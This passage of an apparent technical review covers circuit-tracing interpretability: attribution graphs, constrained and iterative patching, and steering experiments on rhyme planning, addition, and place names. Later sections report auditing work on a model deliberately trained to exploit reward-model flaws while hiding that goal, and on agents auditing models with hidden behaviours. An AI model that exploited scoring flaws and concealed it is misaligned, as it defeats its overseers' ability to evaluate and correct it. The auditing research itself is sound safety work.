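Logs also help people check an agent's work. Anyone with the stored data can repeat a lookup without the model, which they would need to repeat an experiment. In his talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) argues that agents can already run interpretability experiments and that the bottleneck is now reviewing and trusting those experiments. His MechEvalAgent, still unfinished at the time, checks whether an investigation followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and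 whether its findings generalise.

### Would the agents do as well without the graph?

Comparing Circuit Oracle with baselines that lack the graph does not isolate what the graph contributes, because the baselines may differ in other ways too. An ablation would keep the agents the same and change one thing at a time. The abstract mentions no ablations, but these four would be informative:

| Change | What the result would show |
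| --- | --- |
| Remove the graph | How often the agents can guess the answer from the question and their general knowledge |
| Keep the features but remove the edges | Whether following paths adds anything to a list of active features |
| Substitute the graph of an unrelated prompt | Whether the agents invent a plausible explanation when the evidence is irrelevant |
| Remove the steering tool | How much the agents learn from experiments after reading |

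HARP gives a rough idea of what the second ablation might show for secret words, since it does fairly well without edges. It is much less informative about questions like the one about Dallas because, according to Balasubramanian and Feizi, it can't express computations with several steps across layers. A graph should help most on those questions, so they would test Circuit Oracle better than secret words do.

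Removing a tool might improve an agent's answers. *AuditBench* (2026) tested agents on models with hidden behaviours and found that tools that reveal relevant evidence do not always help the agents using them. Agents given a text-completion tool never called it in two-thirds of the runs. A fixed procedure using that tool reliably revealed some hidden behaviours, but agents free to use it as they liked found the same behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

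Steering could also mislead the agents. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often reported misbehaviour they did not have, and the agents followed up these false leads. On one group of models, agents with honesty steering did 11 percentage points worse than the default agent. An agent that can steer transcoder features may have the same problem, so extra rounds of experiments help only if it can interpret the results.

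### Agents that change the model

In January 2026, Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, proposed an agent that would correct a model permanently. The main example is a doctor who disagrees with a diagnosis from an AI system. The agent would:

1. turn the doctor's objection into a hypothesis about which parts of the model encode the mistake;
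2. locate those parts with tools such as transcoders;
3. try several ways of editing the model in parallel and measure their side effects;
4. apply the edit that fixes the mistake with the least damage;
5. check that the fix works on other cases and report what changed.

This could take as few as three rounds: one to locate the mistake, one to test all the candidate edits, and one to check the chosen edit on new cases. Each failed edit could add more rounds. Barez presents the agenda as a proposal, so there is no evidence yet of how many rounds it would need in practice.

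Barez describes activation oracles as "read-only" because they extract information from a model without changing it. Barez proposes instead to judge an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice errors and whether the resulting correction works. Circuit Oracle falls between the two, because its agents can steer features to see what happens, but the steering lasts only for that run.

A permanent edit makes mistakes more harmful, including the expert's. In one of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. Barez treats this as an error because the model did not connect the flight with jet lag. But jet lag does not explain breathlessness, which after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs. Editing the model to favour jet lag would make it more dangerous for later patients with the same symptoms,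 and the final check would catch this only if its test cases included a patient with a clot.

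## Steering and suppressing features after reading the graph

Steering a feature means changing its activation in the original model, and suppressing it means lowering that activation, possibly to zero or below. Readers need these interventions to test an attribution graph because the graph describes the local replacement model, which may reach the same output as the original model in a different way.

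Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in their 18-layer research model, which completes the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". In a graph built with PLTs, one path of length seven consists entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then keep reinforcing each other. The CLT graph shows none of this because the CLT condenses the chain into features in layer 1. If the original model does build up its answer gradually, the CLT graph is easier to read but misrepresents the mechanism.

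Even a transcoder that reproduced every MLP output in its training data could have learned a different function from the MLP's, and the difference would show up only on unfamiliar inputs. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the replacement model's responses to changes match the original's. Measuring it requires making changes in the original model.

### Constrained patching

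A CLT feature writes to many layers, so a researcher has to decide at which layers to change its output. Changing the output to a single layer would test only part of an edge, because an edge sums the effects of everything the source writes before the target reads it.

Adding or subtracting a feature's decoder vector at every layer while the model runs can count the feature's effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 1 unit to the MLP output of each of layers 2 and 3, and in the original model layer 3 produces its unit because of what layer 2 wrote. To remove the feature, a researcher subtracts 1 unit at layer 2. Layer 3 then receives less input and lowers its own output by 1 unit. If the researcher also subtracts the feature's unit at layer 3, that layer's output falls by 2 units instead of 1. Over many layers, the excess can become large.

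Constrained patching avoids this by working out the new MLP outputs in advance:

1. The researcher runs the model on the prompt and records its attention patterns, MLP outputs and feature activations.
2. The researcher chooses a feature, a multiplier M and a range of layers. An M of 2 doubles the feature, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it.
3. For each layer ℓ in the range, software calculates a new MLP output from the recorded one: y′_ℓ = y_ℓ + (M − 1) · a_s · d_s,ℓ. Here a_s is the feature's recorded activation and d_s,ℓ is its decoder vector for that layer. For a group of features, the software adds up the changes.
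4. The model runs again with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these values. After the range, the MLP layers compute their outputs as usual.
5. The researcher compares the later features and the output with those from the first run.

In the example, setting M = 0 fixes the output of layer 3 at its recorded value minus 1, regardless of how the change at layer 2 would have affected it.

The last layer of the range is called the intervention layer. Ending the range early leaves out whatever the feature writes to later layers, but extending it hides some of the consequences of the change. For example, if the range covers layers 1 to 5 and the change affects another feature in layer 3, that feature's effects on the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5 disappear because the software has already fixed those outputs. A range that covered every layer would leave the MLPs nothing to compute, so it could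 not test how the model responds.

Ameisen and colleagues also keep the attention patterns at their recorded values, as in the graph, so their experiments don't show whether changing a feature would have made the model attend to different words.

### Iterative patching

Iterative patching lets a change spread within the chosen range of layers. After changing a feature in layer 1, the software recalculates the features in layer 2 from the altered residual stream, uses them to calculate the next MLP outputs, and continues to the end of the range. The original model then runs the remaining layers on the resulting residual stream.

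This captures more of a feature's effect, but the transcoder computes the consequences within the range. A chain of effects there shows what the replacement model would do, and it is uncertain whether the original model would do the same. Errors can also build up as the software repeatedly converts the residual stream into features and back. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking a graph's edges.

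The choice between iterative and constrained patching is easy to overlook because Hanna and colleagues made iterative patching the default in circuit-tracer. Users who want constrained patching have to select it.

### What a successful test proves

The earlier example with features A, B and C shows which results are informative. Suppose that A and B are in layer 1, C is in layer 4 and the model has eight layers. On the original prompt, C's preactivation is 0.9 and the output is 3.0. A researcher reverses A, changing its activation from 2.0 to −2.0, and fixes the MLP outputs of layers 1 to 3. C's preactivation becomes

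−2.0 × 0.6 + 1.5 × (−0.2) = −1.5,

so C switches off.

The graph predicted that C would switch off, which could be calculated without running the model, and the experiment was almost certain to confirm it. C reads what the first three layers wrote, and the researcher had fixed their MLP outputs and the attention patterns. The weight of 0.6 comes from the same decoder vectors, encoder vector and attention patterns that produce the effect in the experiment. The size of the effect could differ slightly from the prediction if the normalisation denominators change. Ameisen and colleagues accept that steering experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct effects between features.

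The effect on the output is uncertain. In the replacement model, C would contribute nothing and A would contribute −2.0 × 0.15 = −0.3, so the output would fall from 3.0 to −0.3. But layers 4 to 8 of the original model contain neurons, not feature C, and those neurons may respond differently. According to Lindsey and colleagues, effects after the intervention layer can differ from the graph because mechanisms the graph missed overwhelm a direct effect, or because an indirect effect does not exist in the original model. Components that were inactive on the original prompt could also switch on and compensate for the change.

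Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. Outputs are also easier to interpret than features, because a word such as "Sacramento" doesn't need a label. But a change in output is strong evidence only if it is specific, because Birardi and Paulo's controls showed that suppressing random features often removes the correct answer too.

### The Dallas experiments

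The Dallas graph suggests that two branches meet at "Austin", one from Dallas through Texas and the other from the word "capital". If so, suppressing one branch should leave the other mostly unchanged.

Lindsey and colleagues found this pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on Texas. The model's outputs also fit this pattern. With the Dallas features suppressed, it named other state capitals, so it seemed to have lost the information about which state was meant but not the requirement to name a capital. With the "say a capital" features suppressed, it gave answers that were not capitals.

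Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. When the researchers suppressed Dallas, any Texas features within the patched layers were bound to weaken, because the graph has direct edges between them. A group within those layers that had no strong edge from Dallas could not change much. The effect on "say Austin" is more informative where it depends on later layers that were free to respond. The outputs are the best evidence because the two suppressions produced different kinds of mistake, each matching the missing step. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

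Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, reports a similar demonstration in Gemma 2 2B. Suppressing the Texas group changed the answer to Albany, the capital of New York. Suppressing the "capital" group changed it to Texas, as if the model had identified the state but not its capital. Lin calls these results "pretty strong evidence" for the two steps but not proof. Arora and colleagues also got Texas when they suppressed a group of neurons for capital cities in Llama 3.1 8B.

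### Swapping Texas for California

A swap is a harder test because it has to produce one particular new answer. If the model reaches "Austin" through a representation of Texas, replacing that representation with one of California should change the output to "Sacramento".

The Dallas graph does not contain the California features needed to replace the Texas ones. It includes only features that are active on the prompt, and a sentence about Dallas is unlikely to activate features for California. Lindsey and colleagues therefore needed the second graph, for Oakland, where a group of California features occupied the position that the Texas group had in the first. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group on the Dallas prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento".

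Lindsey and colleagues made similar swaps with other places. The swaps needed much stronger activations when the new place was not a US state. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into a mechanism handling a state. This is plausible, but a stronger activation is also more likely to produce the answer through a route that the model would not normally use.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the California swap in Gemma 2 2B and published their settings. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 at the position of "Dallas" and set the California features to 10 times their original value. The original value presumably comes from the Oakland prompt, since multiplying an inactive feature by 10 would still give zero. These are the five most likely next words before and after the swap:

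| Before | Probability | After | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austin | 44.1% | Sacramento | 30.3% |
| not | 7.7% | San | 11.2% |
| the | 5.3% | Austin | 8.7% |
| Texas | 4.1% | not | 7.7% |
| Fort | 3.6% | the | 4.1% |

The probabilities seem to be for a slightly different sentence, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", which heads the chart in the paper. "San" is probably the start of a name such as San Francisco or San Diego, so the California features may promote Californian cities in general as well as the capital. "Austin" also keeps some of its probability, perhaps through the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, since the swap did not change the Dallas features, or through Texas features outside the group.

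The intervention covered layers 16 to 21. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, numbered from 0, so only the MLPs in the last four layers could respond to the change. The swap is good evidence that the model can use a representation of California to name Sacramento, but weaker evidence about how the MLPs in layers 16 to 21 normally turn a state into its capital, because the intervention fixed their outputs.

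### Choosing the group, the layer and the strength

A graph helps researchers decide what to test, but it doesn't specify several of the intervention settings. Researchers usually choose these settings after reading the graph, and sometimes after seeing the results of earlier interventions.

Someone who suppresses ten groups of features and reports only the three that had the expected effect will make the graph look more reliable than it is. In the "DAG" acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by showing the effect of suppressing every group. But even a group that has the expected effect may contain features that don't belong. If two of its six features produce the whole effect, suppressing all six together will not reveal that the other four contribute nothing.

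The intervention layer also has to suit the features. Hanna and colleagues chose a range that ended late enough for all their features to have an effect. A feature in layer 20, for example, writes nothing before layer 20, so intervening on it over a range that ended at layer 19 would have had no effect. Ameisen and colleagues' practice of keeping the layer with the largest effect can make an unimportant group of features look important. Suppose suppressing an irrelevant group has a 10% chance of changing the output noticeably at any one layer. If the results at different layers were independent, trying 16 layers would give an 81% chance of at least one noticeable change. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring layers tend to give similar results. Running the same search on random features would show how much of the effect comes from the search.

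Measuring the effect at different intervention layers is more useful than reporting only the largest effect, because the graph also predicts how the effect should vary with the layer. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act on the output mostly through groups in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing these features to level off before layer 13, then shrink as the intervention extended into later layers and stopped the groups there from responding. They checked this by plotting the effect for different intervention layers. A feature that affected the output by another route would probably produce a different curve.

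The strength of an intervention is the hardest setting to justify. To suppress a feature enough to change the output meaningfully, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set it to a negative multiple of its original value rather than to zero. When they activated features from another prompt, they often had to set them well above their usual values. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features play the roles that the graph suggests.

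This could happen in the three-feature example if a fourth feature, D, represented the same concept as A and added 0.6 to C's preactivation, but the reader left D out of the group.

| A's activation | C's preactivation without D | C's preactivation with D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 (original) | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.9 |

With D present, removing A may leave C active, and a reader might wrongly conclude that A does not matter. Reversing A switches C off because it also cancels D's contribution. Error nodes could have the same effect as D if they carry part of the concept.

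Transcoder features are never negative when a model runs normally, so a multiple of −4 puts the model in a state that the feature could not produce on any text. The model's response may then reveal little about its usual behaviour. A very high positive value raises a similar problem.

Groups of features also differ in how strongly they must be steered to change the output. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues first multiplied each group by −1. This had little effect on the output for "say _A", the group that promotes A as the second letter. They explain that this group contains one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and that it influences the output through another group. Multiplying "say _A" by −5 did have an effect. Their explanation is reasonable, but a researcher who keeps increasing the strength until the output changes cannot get a result that counts against the graph.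 Stating the maximum strength in advance would solve this.

### How much tuning weakens the evidence

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, and they tried to decide which cases to study before running interventions. Fixing the labels first prevents a common form of self-deception, in which a researcher sees what suppressing a group does and then renames the group to match. If the "Texas" group had affected the word "capital", the label would have been wrong, and they could not have changed it without breaking their own rule.

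The rule does not fix the layer or the strength, so researchers can still tune both to get the predicted result. This is a serious concern when the prediction is only a small change in probability, such as "Austin" becoming less likely, because a search over layers and strengths is quite likely to find a setting that works. It is a minor concern for the Dallas swap, because a search is much less likely to produce "Sacramento" by accident. Birardi and Paulo's control with shuffled labels supports this, since even a long search never produced the intended capital.

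Ameisen and colleagues describe their own validation as very coarse. They usually change a whole group of features and check whether other groups and the output move in the expected direction. In principle, a graph should also predict the effect of any feature on any other, but tests of these more detailed predictions across many features are less favourable than the case studies.

### Steering from the graph itself

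In August 2025, Neuronpedia added steering to its graph pages, so a reader can now suppress a node or a group of nodes without leaving the graph. Steering worked at first for Gemma 2 2B but not for Qwen 3. People could already run interventions with the open-source tools Anthropic had announced in May, but in circuit-tracer this means writing code that specifies a feature's layer, its position in the prompt, its number and its new value. CLT-Forge, by Draye and colleagues, similarly lets users group features and intervene on a whole group from the same screen.

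Neuronpedia also lets readers steer with features that are not in the graph. For the California swap, Lin searched for a California feature by name, chose a position and a strength, and got "Sacramento" without computing a graph for Oakland. This is quicker, but the reader has to trust the feature's label. The Oakland graph is a better basis for choosing a feature because it shows which California features the model used to answer the same question.

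Easier steering makes readers more likely to test their explanations, but also makes it easier to keep adjusting the strength until the expected word appears. The web address of the annotated Dallas graph does not record interventions, so someone who opens it cannot tell how many attempts a successful test took.

Adjusting one setting at a time also takes more rounds than a planned experiment would. A script could run five strengths at each of 20 layers as a single batch of 100 runs, which would show the failures as well as the successes. In their 2025 overview, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues listed automating such experiments as an open question. Birardi and Paulo's program has since automated part of the work for simple factual questions, but a person still had to decide what kind of swap would test the explanation.

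## What the graph showed and what steering added in published cases

The Dallas experiments mostly confirmed what the graph had suggested. In other published cases, the graph contradicted what researchers expected, or an experiment changed how they interpreted the graph. These cases are selected successes, so they show that such results are possible but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues call theirs existence proofs.

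As with Dallas, each case below includes both the number of rounds the steps take in the order described and the fewest rounds that could have produced the same results.

### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could improvise, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" first and writing a line that leads to it. Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining to select the last word.

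Tracing the graph back from "rabbit" led to an important group of features at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" there, which had positive edges to features at the end of the second line that promote the token "rabbit". The graph had therefore cast doubt on the idea that the model improvises, choosing its rhyme only at the end of the line, before anyone ran an intervention.

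Lindsey and colleagues tested the path in Claude itself by suppressing the planned words at the line break and injecting others, which changed the probability of the last word as predicted. They then tried one intervention at each position in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and activating a "green" feature from another poem, and it worked only at the line break.

This is good evidence for a plan. If the "green" feature only pushed the model to say "green", it should have worked best just before the last word. But part of the result may come from the method. Lindsey and colleagues normally hold attention patterns fixed, so a feature injected in the middle of the line can affect the last word only if later positions already attended to that position.

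The first graph also did not show whether the plan affected the rest of the line. A second graph, for the word "like", showed the "rabbit" features promoting features for comparisons. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording to suit "habit". When Lindsey and colleagues let the model rewrite the whole line, sampling 500 versions per experiment, it wrote different sentences to reach different final words. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

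"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also reports injecting "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of the printed successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may promote related words too.

The 70% does not measure how often Claude plans, because the researchers supplied the plan. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, Claude may have improvised, or the CLT may have had no feature for the planned word.

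The study takes seven rounds as described, but two would have been enough. Software could have computed the graphs for every word of the line and the graph for the "green" poem in the first round. The second round could have included every intervention at every position.

### Do other models plan?

A smaller model seems to improvise on the same couplet. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave it to Gemma 2 2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They worked with sparse autoencoder features and counted a feature as planning for a later word if it met two criteria:

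- The later word is among the tokens that the feature most promotes.
- Subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next word and at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the text.

The search found no features that met both criteria at any point in the line. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last step. However, the criteria cover only features that promote a particular word, so the search would miss cases where the model had settled on a sound but not a word.

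Nainani and colleagues also applied the criteria to 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, and found planning in some places and improvisation in others. In one task, the model had to write code to sort a list by the second element of each item, which Python numbers as 1. A feature promoting "1" was active 11 tokens before the "1" appeared. When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and never wrote the instruction to use the second element.

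Another of their examples is less convincing. The task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, and they trace the plan for a "2" in the formula to a feature on the word "find" in the instructions. Suppressing the feature made the model write a wrong formula. But if the instructions said something like "find the n-th tetrahedral number", the model had not yet read what to compute when it processed "find", so the feature could hardly have been a plan for the correct formula.

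Checking every feature at every position would take about 42 million tests for a typical prompt (the paper's figure of 4.2 million seems to be a slip). Nainani and colleagues therefore start by selecting features that help explain the next token, then steer related features together in clusters of about 50. For clusters that pass this test, they work backwards to find the earliest position where the plan has an effect. Many of these tests depend on earlier results, but most of the choices follow fixed rules, as in ACDC.

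Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a very different conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reported planning even in the smallest. Their method needs no transcoder. They average a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with one sound, do the same for another sound, and compute

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme).

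They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, choosing the layer and position that worked best. The models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had rhymed without steering, except for some of the models that were worst at rhyming.

An improvising model could also pass this test. It might generate most of the second line without using the rhyme, then retrieve the required sound from the first line when choosing the last word. Changing the stored sound would then change the last word even though the model had not planned ahead.

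Evidence for planning therefore has to come from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" should lead to "trick" or a rhyme for it more often than a line written for another rhyme would. Every model did better than chance. Shared subject matter could explain some of this result, because first lines ending in "night" or "light" are probably about similar things, and the second line usually continues the subject.

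Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for calling something planning:

- **Forward planning:** the model has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept more than one token later.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write words that lead up to it.

One example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and suppressing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would probably write "is" even with the representation suppressed, so this would not be backward planning.

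Hanna and Ameisen computed graphs for up to 100 couplets in each of five Qwen 3 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. In the larger models, the mechanism they found resembled looking back for the rhyme. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching end of a line become active. The model then attends to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme sound are active, and these activate similar features in the second line. The graph treats attention as fixed, so they used further experiments to establish the attention step.

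The researchers then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those from another couplet. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. Without steering, the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time.

Hanna and Ameisen's test for backward planning was mostly negative. Steering changed the words in the second line but did little to make them lead to the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original line and the one written under steering, then had the models complete each. With steering still on, the models were about equally likely to complete either line with the new rhyme. With steering off, they completed even the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

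Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen 3 models. Their results are compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's if the rhyme affects the wording only slightly, because such an effect could beat chance in Maar and colleagues' test but be too weak to show up in Hanna and Ameisen's.

Planning in Qwen 3 is clearer when the model must choose between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the correct article is "an" because the word that follows it is "accountant". The largest of the five Qwen 3 models got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the smallest two always wrote "a". The graphs contained features for "accountant" that activated features promoting "an".

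Setting such planning features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many of the failures. Multiplying random features did not help. The interventions had almost no effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default. The "accountant" features must act mostly through other features, rather than by raising the score of "an" directly, because the effects became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed.

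As described, this experiment takes three rounds, and the one on couplets takes at least four because Hanna and Ameisen searched by hand for suitable steering strengths. Two rounds could have been enough for each if the second had used a fixed list of strengths.

### Adding 36 and 59

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. Earlier research had suggested that language models add by combining rough rules, but Ameisen and colleagues do not say what they expected.

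The graph supports the rough rules, not Claude's explanation. In one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths use the approximate size of the two numbers to estimate a sum near 92, and combining that estimate with the final digit gives 95.

The combination feature is necessary because a single feature cannot detect every pair of numbers with a given sum. Its preactivation p is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so

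p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4).

Suppose each addend contributes separately to the feature's input. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both activate the feature, their combined input is more than twice the threshold. The combined input from 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 is the same, so at least one of them must also activate the feature, though neither equals 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step.

Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled some features from text examples, including the one for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They thought it detected sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to follow the text where it was active. They corrected this by running all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotting where each feature was active. A feature for sums ending in 5 would be active on 1,000 of these, including 17 + 28, while one for numbers ending in 6 and 9 would be active on only 200.

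Someone studying addition could plan these 10,000 runs before seeing the graph, so the runs don't add a round of experiments. But few subjects allow such a complete check. For example, nobody can list every request a model might refuse, so mistakes in labelling refusal features would be much harder to detect.

Interventions confirmed that the paths are largely separate. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path weakened, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as one would expect if it kept the rough size but added 9 to 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but adding the remaining digit to itself does not reliably predict the new digit.

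Reading the text examples also led to a new experiment. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in some academic citations that contained no written sums. In one, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Lindsey and colleagues computed a graph for the citation and recognised five features from the simple sums. When they replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected.

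The original sum takes three rounds as described and needs at least two. Including the citation prompt raises the count as described to five and the minimum to three, because nobody could have chosen that prompt without first knowing which feature to look up.

### Tracing a hidden goal

Sam Marks and Johannes Treutlein had helped develop a language model with the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The language model was trained on texts that described various flaws, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training rewarded it for exploiting some of these flaws and penalised it for mentioning them.

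Lindsey and colleagues knew about the goal, so they looked for how it affected the model's answers. They trained a CLT with 10 million features and found one that, in ordinary text, was active almost only in passages about the flaws. But it was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. When they removed the labels marking the human and the assistant, it was active in only one of them. They could make this comparison without a graph or an intervention.

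The graphs then showed how the goal could affect particular answers. The conversation format activates features related to the flaws, and these combine with features for the subject to promote an unusual addition. In one example, the model lists law schools and then tells the user to vote or to call 9-1-1 if they see a crime. Suppressing the flaw-related features had these effects:

| Behaviour | Before | After |
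| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds a verse about the task after a poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Mentions calling 9-1-1 after the law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Mentions voting after the law schools | 56% | 0% |
| Names the best ingredient for soup | Chocolate | Vegetables |

The law school figures come from 50 samples per condition, so the drops are far too large to be due to chance. The poem figures are harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues also say that the model adds such a verse about 85% of the time, so the 48% presumably measures something narrower.

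The soup result was the hardest to predict from the graph. The path from the flaw-related features to "chocolate" was weak, and stronger paths ran through features for recipes in general. Suppressing the flaw-related features still changed the answer, although the graph might have led a reader to expect little difference. "Chocolate" may have been only slightly ahead of "vegetables", or the negative steering may have removed more than the features originally contributed.

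These interventions are good evidence that the features help cause the behaviour, although suppressing unrelated features would show how easily any disruption stops it. They are weaker evidence that graphs could uncover an unknown goal, because the researchers already knew what to look for. The study as described takes three rounds, but two would have been enough because the researchers could have run the test conversations and computed the graphs in the same round.

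### Recovering a known mechanism

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares an attribution graph with a known mechanism, the one GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences about how long a war lasted. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found MLP neurons that promote years after the war's starting year and suppress earlier ones. If circuit tracing works, the graph should contain similar features.

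Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features and computed a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It then took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely answers. For each feature, it ran about 100 sentences with different starting years and calculated

contribution to a year = v · u,

where v is everything the feature writes, summed over layers, and u is the vector that converts the residual stream into the score for that year. This gives a grid of starting years against possible answers, which Goodfire could compare with the grids for the original neurons.

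The graph showed relevant features without the many experiments that the original study needed. But individual features did not reproduce the comparison as cleanly as the neurons had. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" promotes high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature is active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promotes answers from about 10 to 30, which looks more like a special case than a general comparison.

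Several features had no clear counterpart in the original study. One promotes even years when the starting year is odd. In ordinary text, it is most active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons". Another promotes multiples of 5. A third promotes low numbers when the starting year is below 27, which is the opposite of what the task requires, yet it ranked 14th of 137 features by influence.

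Goodfire suggests that selecting features from a single prompt may have included some that don't matter for the task in general. Another possibility is that many narrow features together perform the comparison that each neuron performs more broadly. If they do, the sum of all the active features' grids should switch from negative to positive near the starting year, which could be tested without interventions.

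Goodfire reports no steering, so it is unclear whether GPT-2 uses the feature for odd and even years. If it does, suppressing the feature should make odd answers more likely. The analysis takes two rounds as published, but one would be enough because Goodfire could have chosen the starting years before seeing the graph.

### The cases compared

The last column gives the number of rounds as described, then the minimum.

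| Case | Expectation | What the graph suggested | What interventions added | Rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Couplet in Claude (Lindsey and colleagues) | Improvisation | Candidate rhymes at the line break | The plan affects the whole line, and steering works only at the line break | 7 / 2 |
| Couplets in Qwen 3 (Hanna and Ameisen) | Possibly planning, as in Claude | The model looks back for the rhyme sound | Forward planning, but little backward planning | At least 4 / 2 |
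| "A" or "an" in Qwen 3 (Hanna and Ameisen) | Possibly planning | The planned noun promotes the article | Most of the effect passes through other features | 3 / 2 |
| 36 + 59 (Ameisen and colleagues) | None stated | Separate paths for last digit and rough size | The paths are largely separate, but one wrong answer was 91 instead of 92 | 3 / 2 |
| Hidden goal (Lindsey and colleagues) | A known goal affects answers | Conversation format activates flaw-related features | Suppression reduces the behaviour, even where the path looked weak | 3 / 2 |
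| Later years in GPT-2 (Goodfire) | Features like the known neurons | Relevant but narrower features, plus some unexpected ones | None reported | 2 / 1 |

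## How well the graph predicts the effects of interventions

If a graph correctly predicted every intervention, a reader could calculate the results from the stored edges without running the experiments. Ameisen and colleagues measured how close their graphs come to this, mainly in the 18-layer research model. The graphs identified the most important features fairly well, but predicted the effects of a change several layers later much less accurately.

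### Ranking the effects of single features

In the first test, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They used constrained patching, which fixes MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. They then compared the changes with three numbers they already had: each feature's activation, its direct edge to the output, and its influence, which also counts indirect routes. Influence was the best predictor and activation the worst, which supports using influence for pruning.

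The second test measured how features affect one another. After suppressing a feature, the researchers recorded how much each later feature changed relative to its original activation. The Spearman correlation between graph influence and the size of this change was 0.72, averaged over 20 prompts. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The square of 0.72 is 0.52, so the graph's ranking accounts for roughly half of the variation in the measured ranking. In the three examples that Ameisen and colleagues plotted, few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no measured effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

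The researchers patched each feature's own layer and the next two, a range they call arbitrary. Direct effects within or just after that range were almost certain to match the graph, so part of the 0.72 comes from arithmetic rather than from the model's behaviour. The test may also underrate the graph, because a CLT feature can write to many more layers, and its influence includes those later effects while the patch leaves them out. A stricter test would use only pairs of features with no direct edge between them.

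The correlation also doesn't measure whether the graph predicts the sign of each effect. Influence is unsigned, so Ameisen and colleagues compared it with the absolute size of each change. A graph could score 0.72 and still be wrong about which features promote others and which suppress them.

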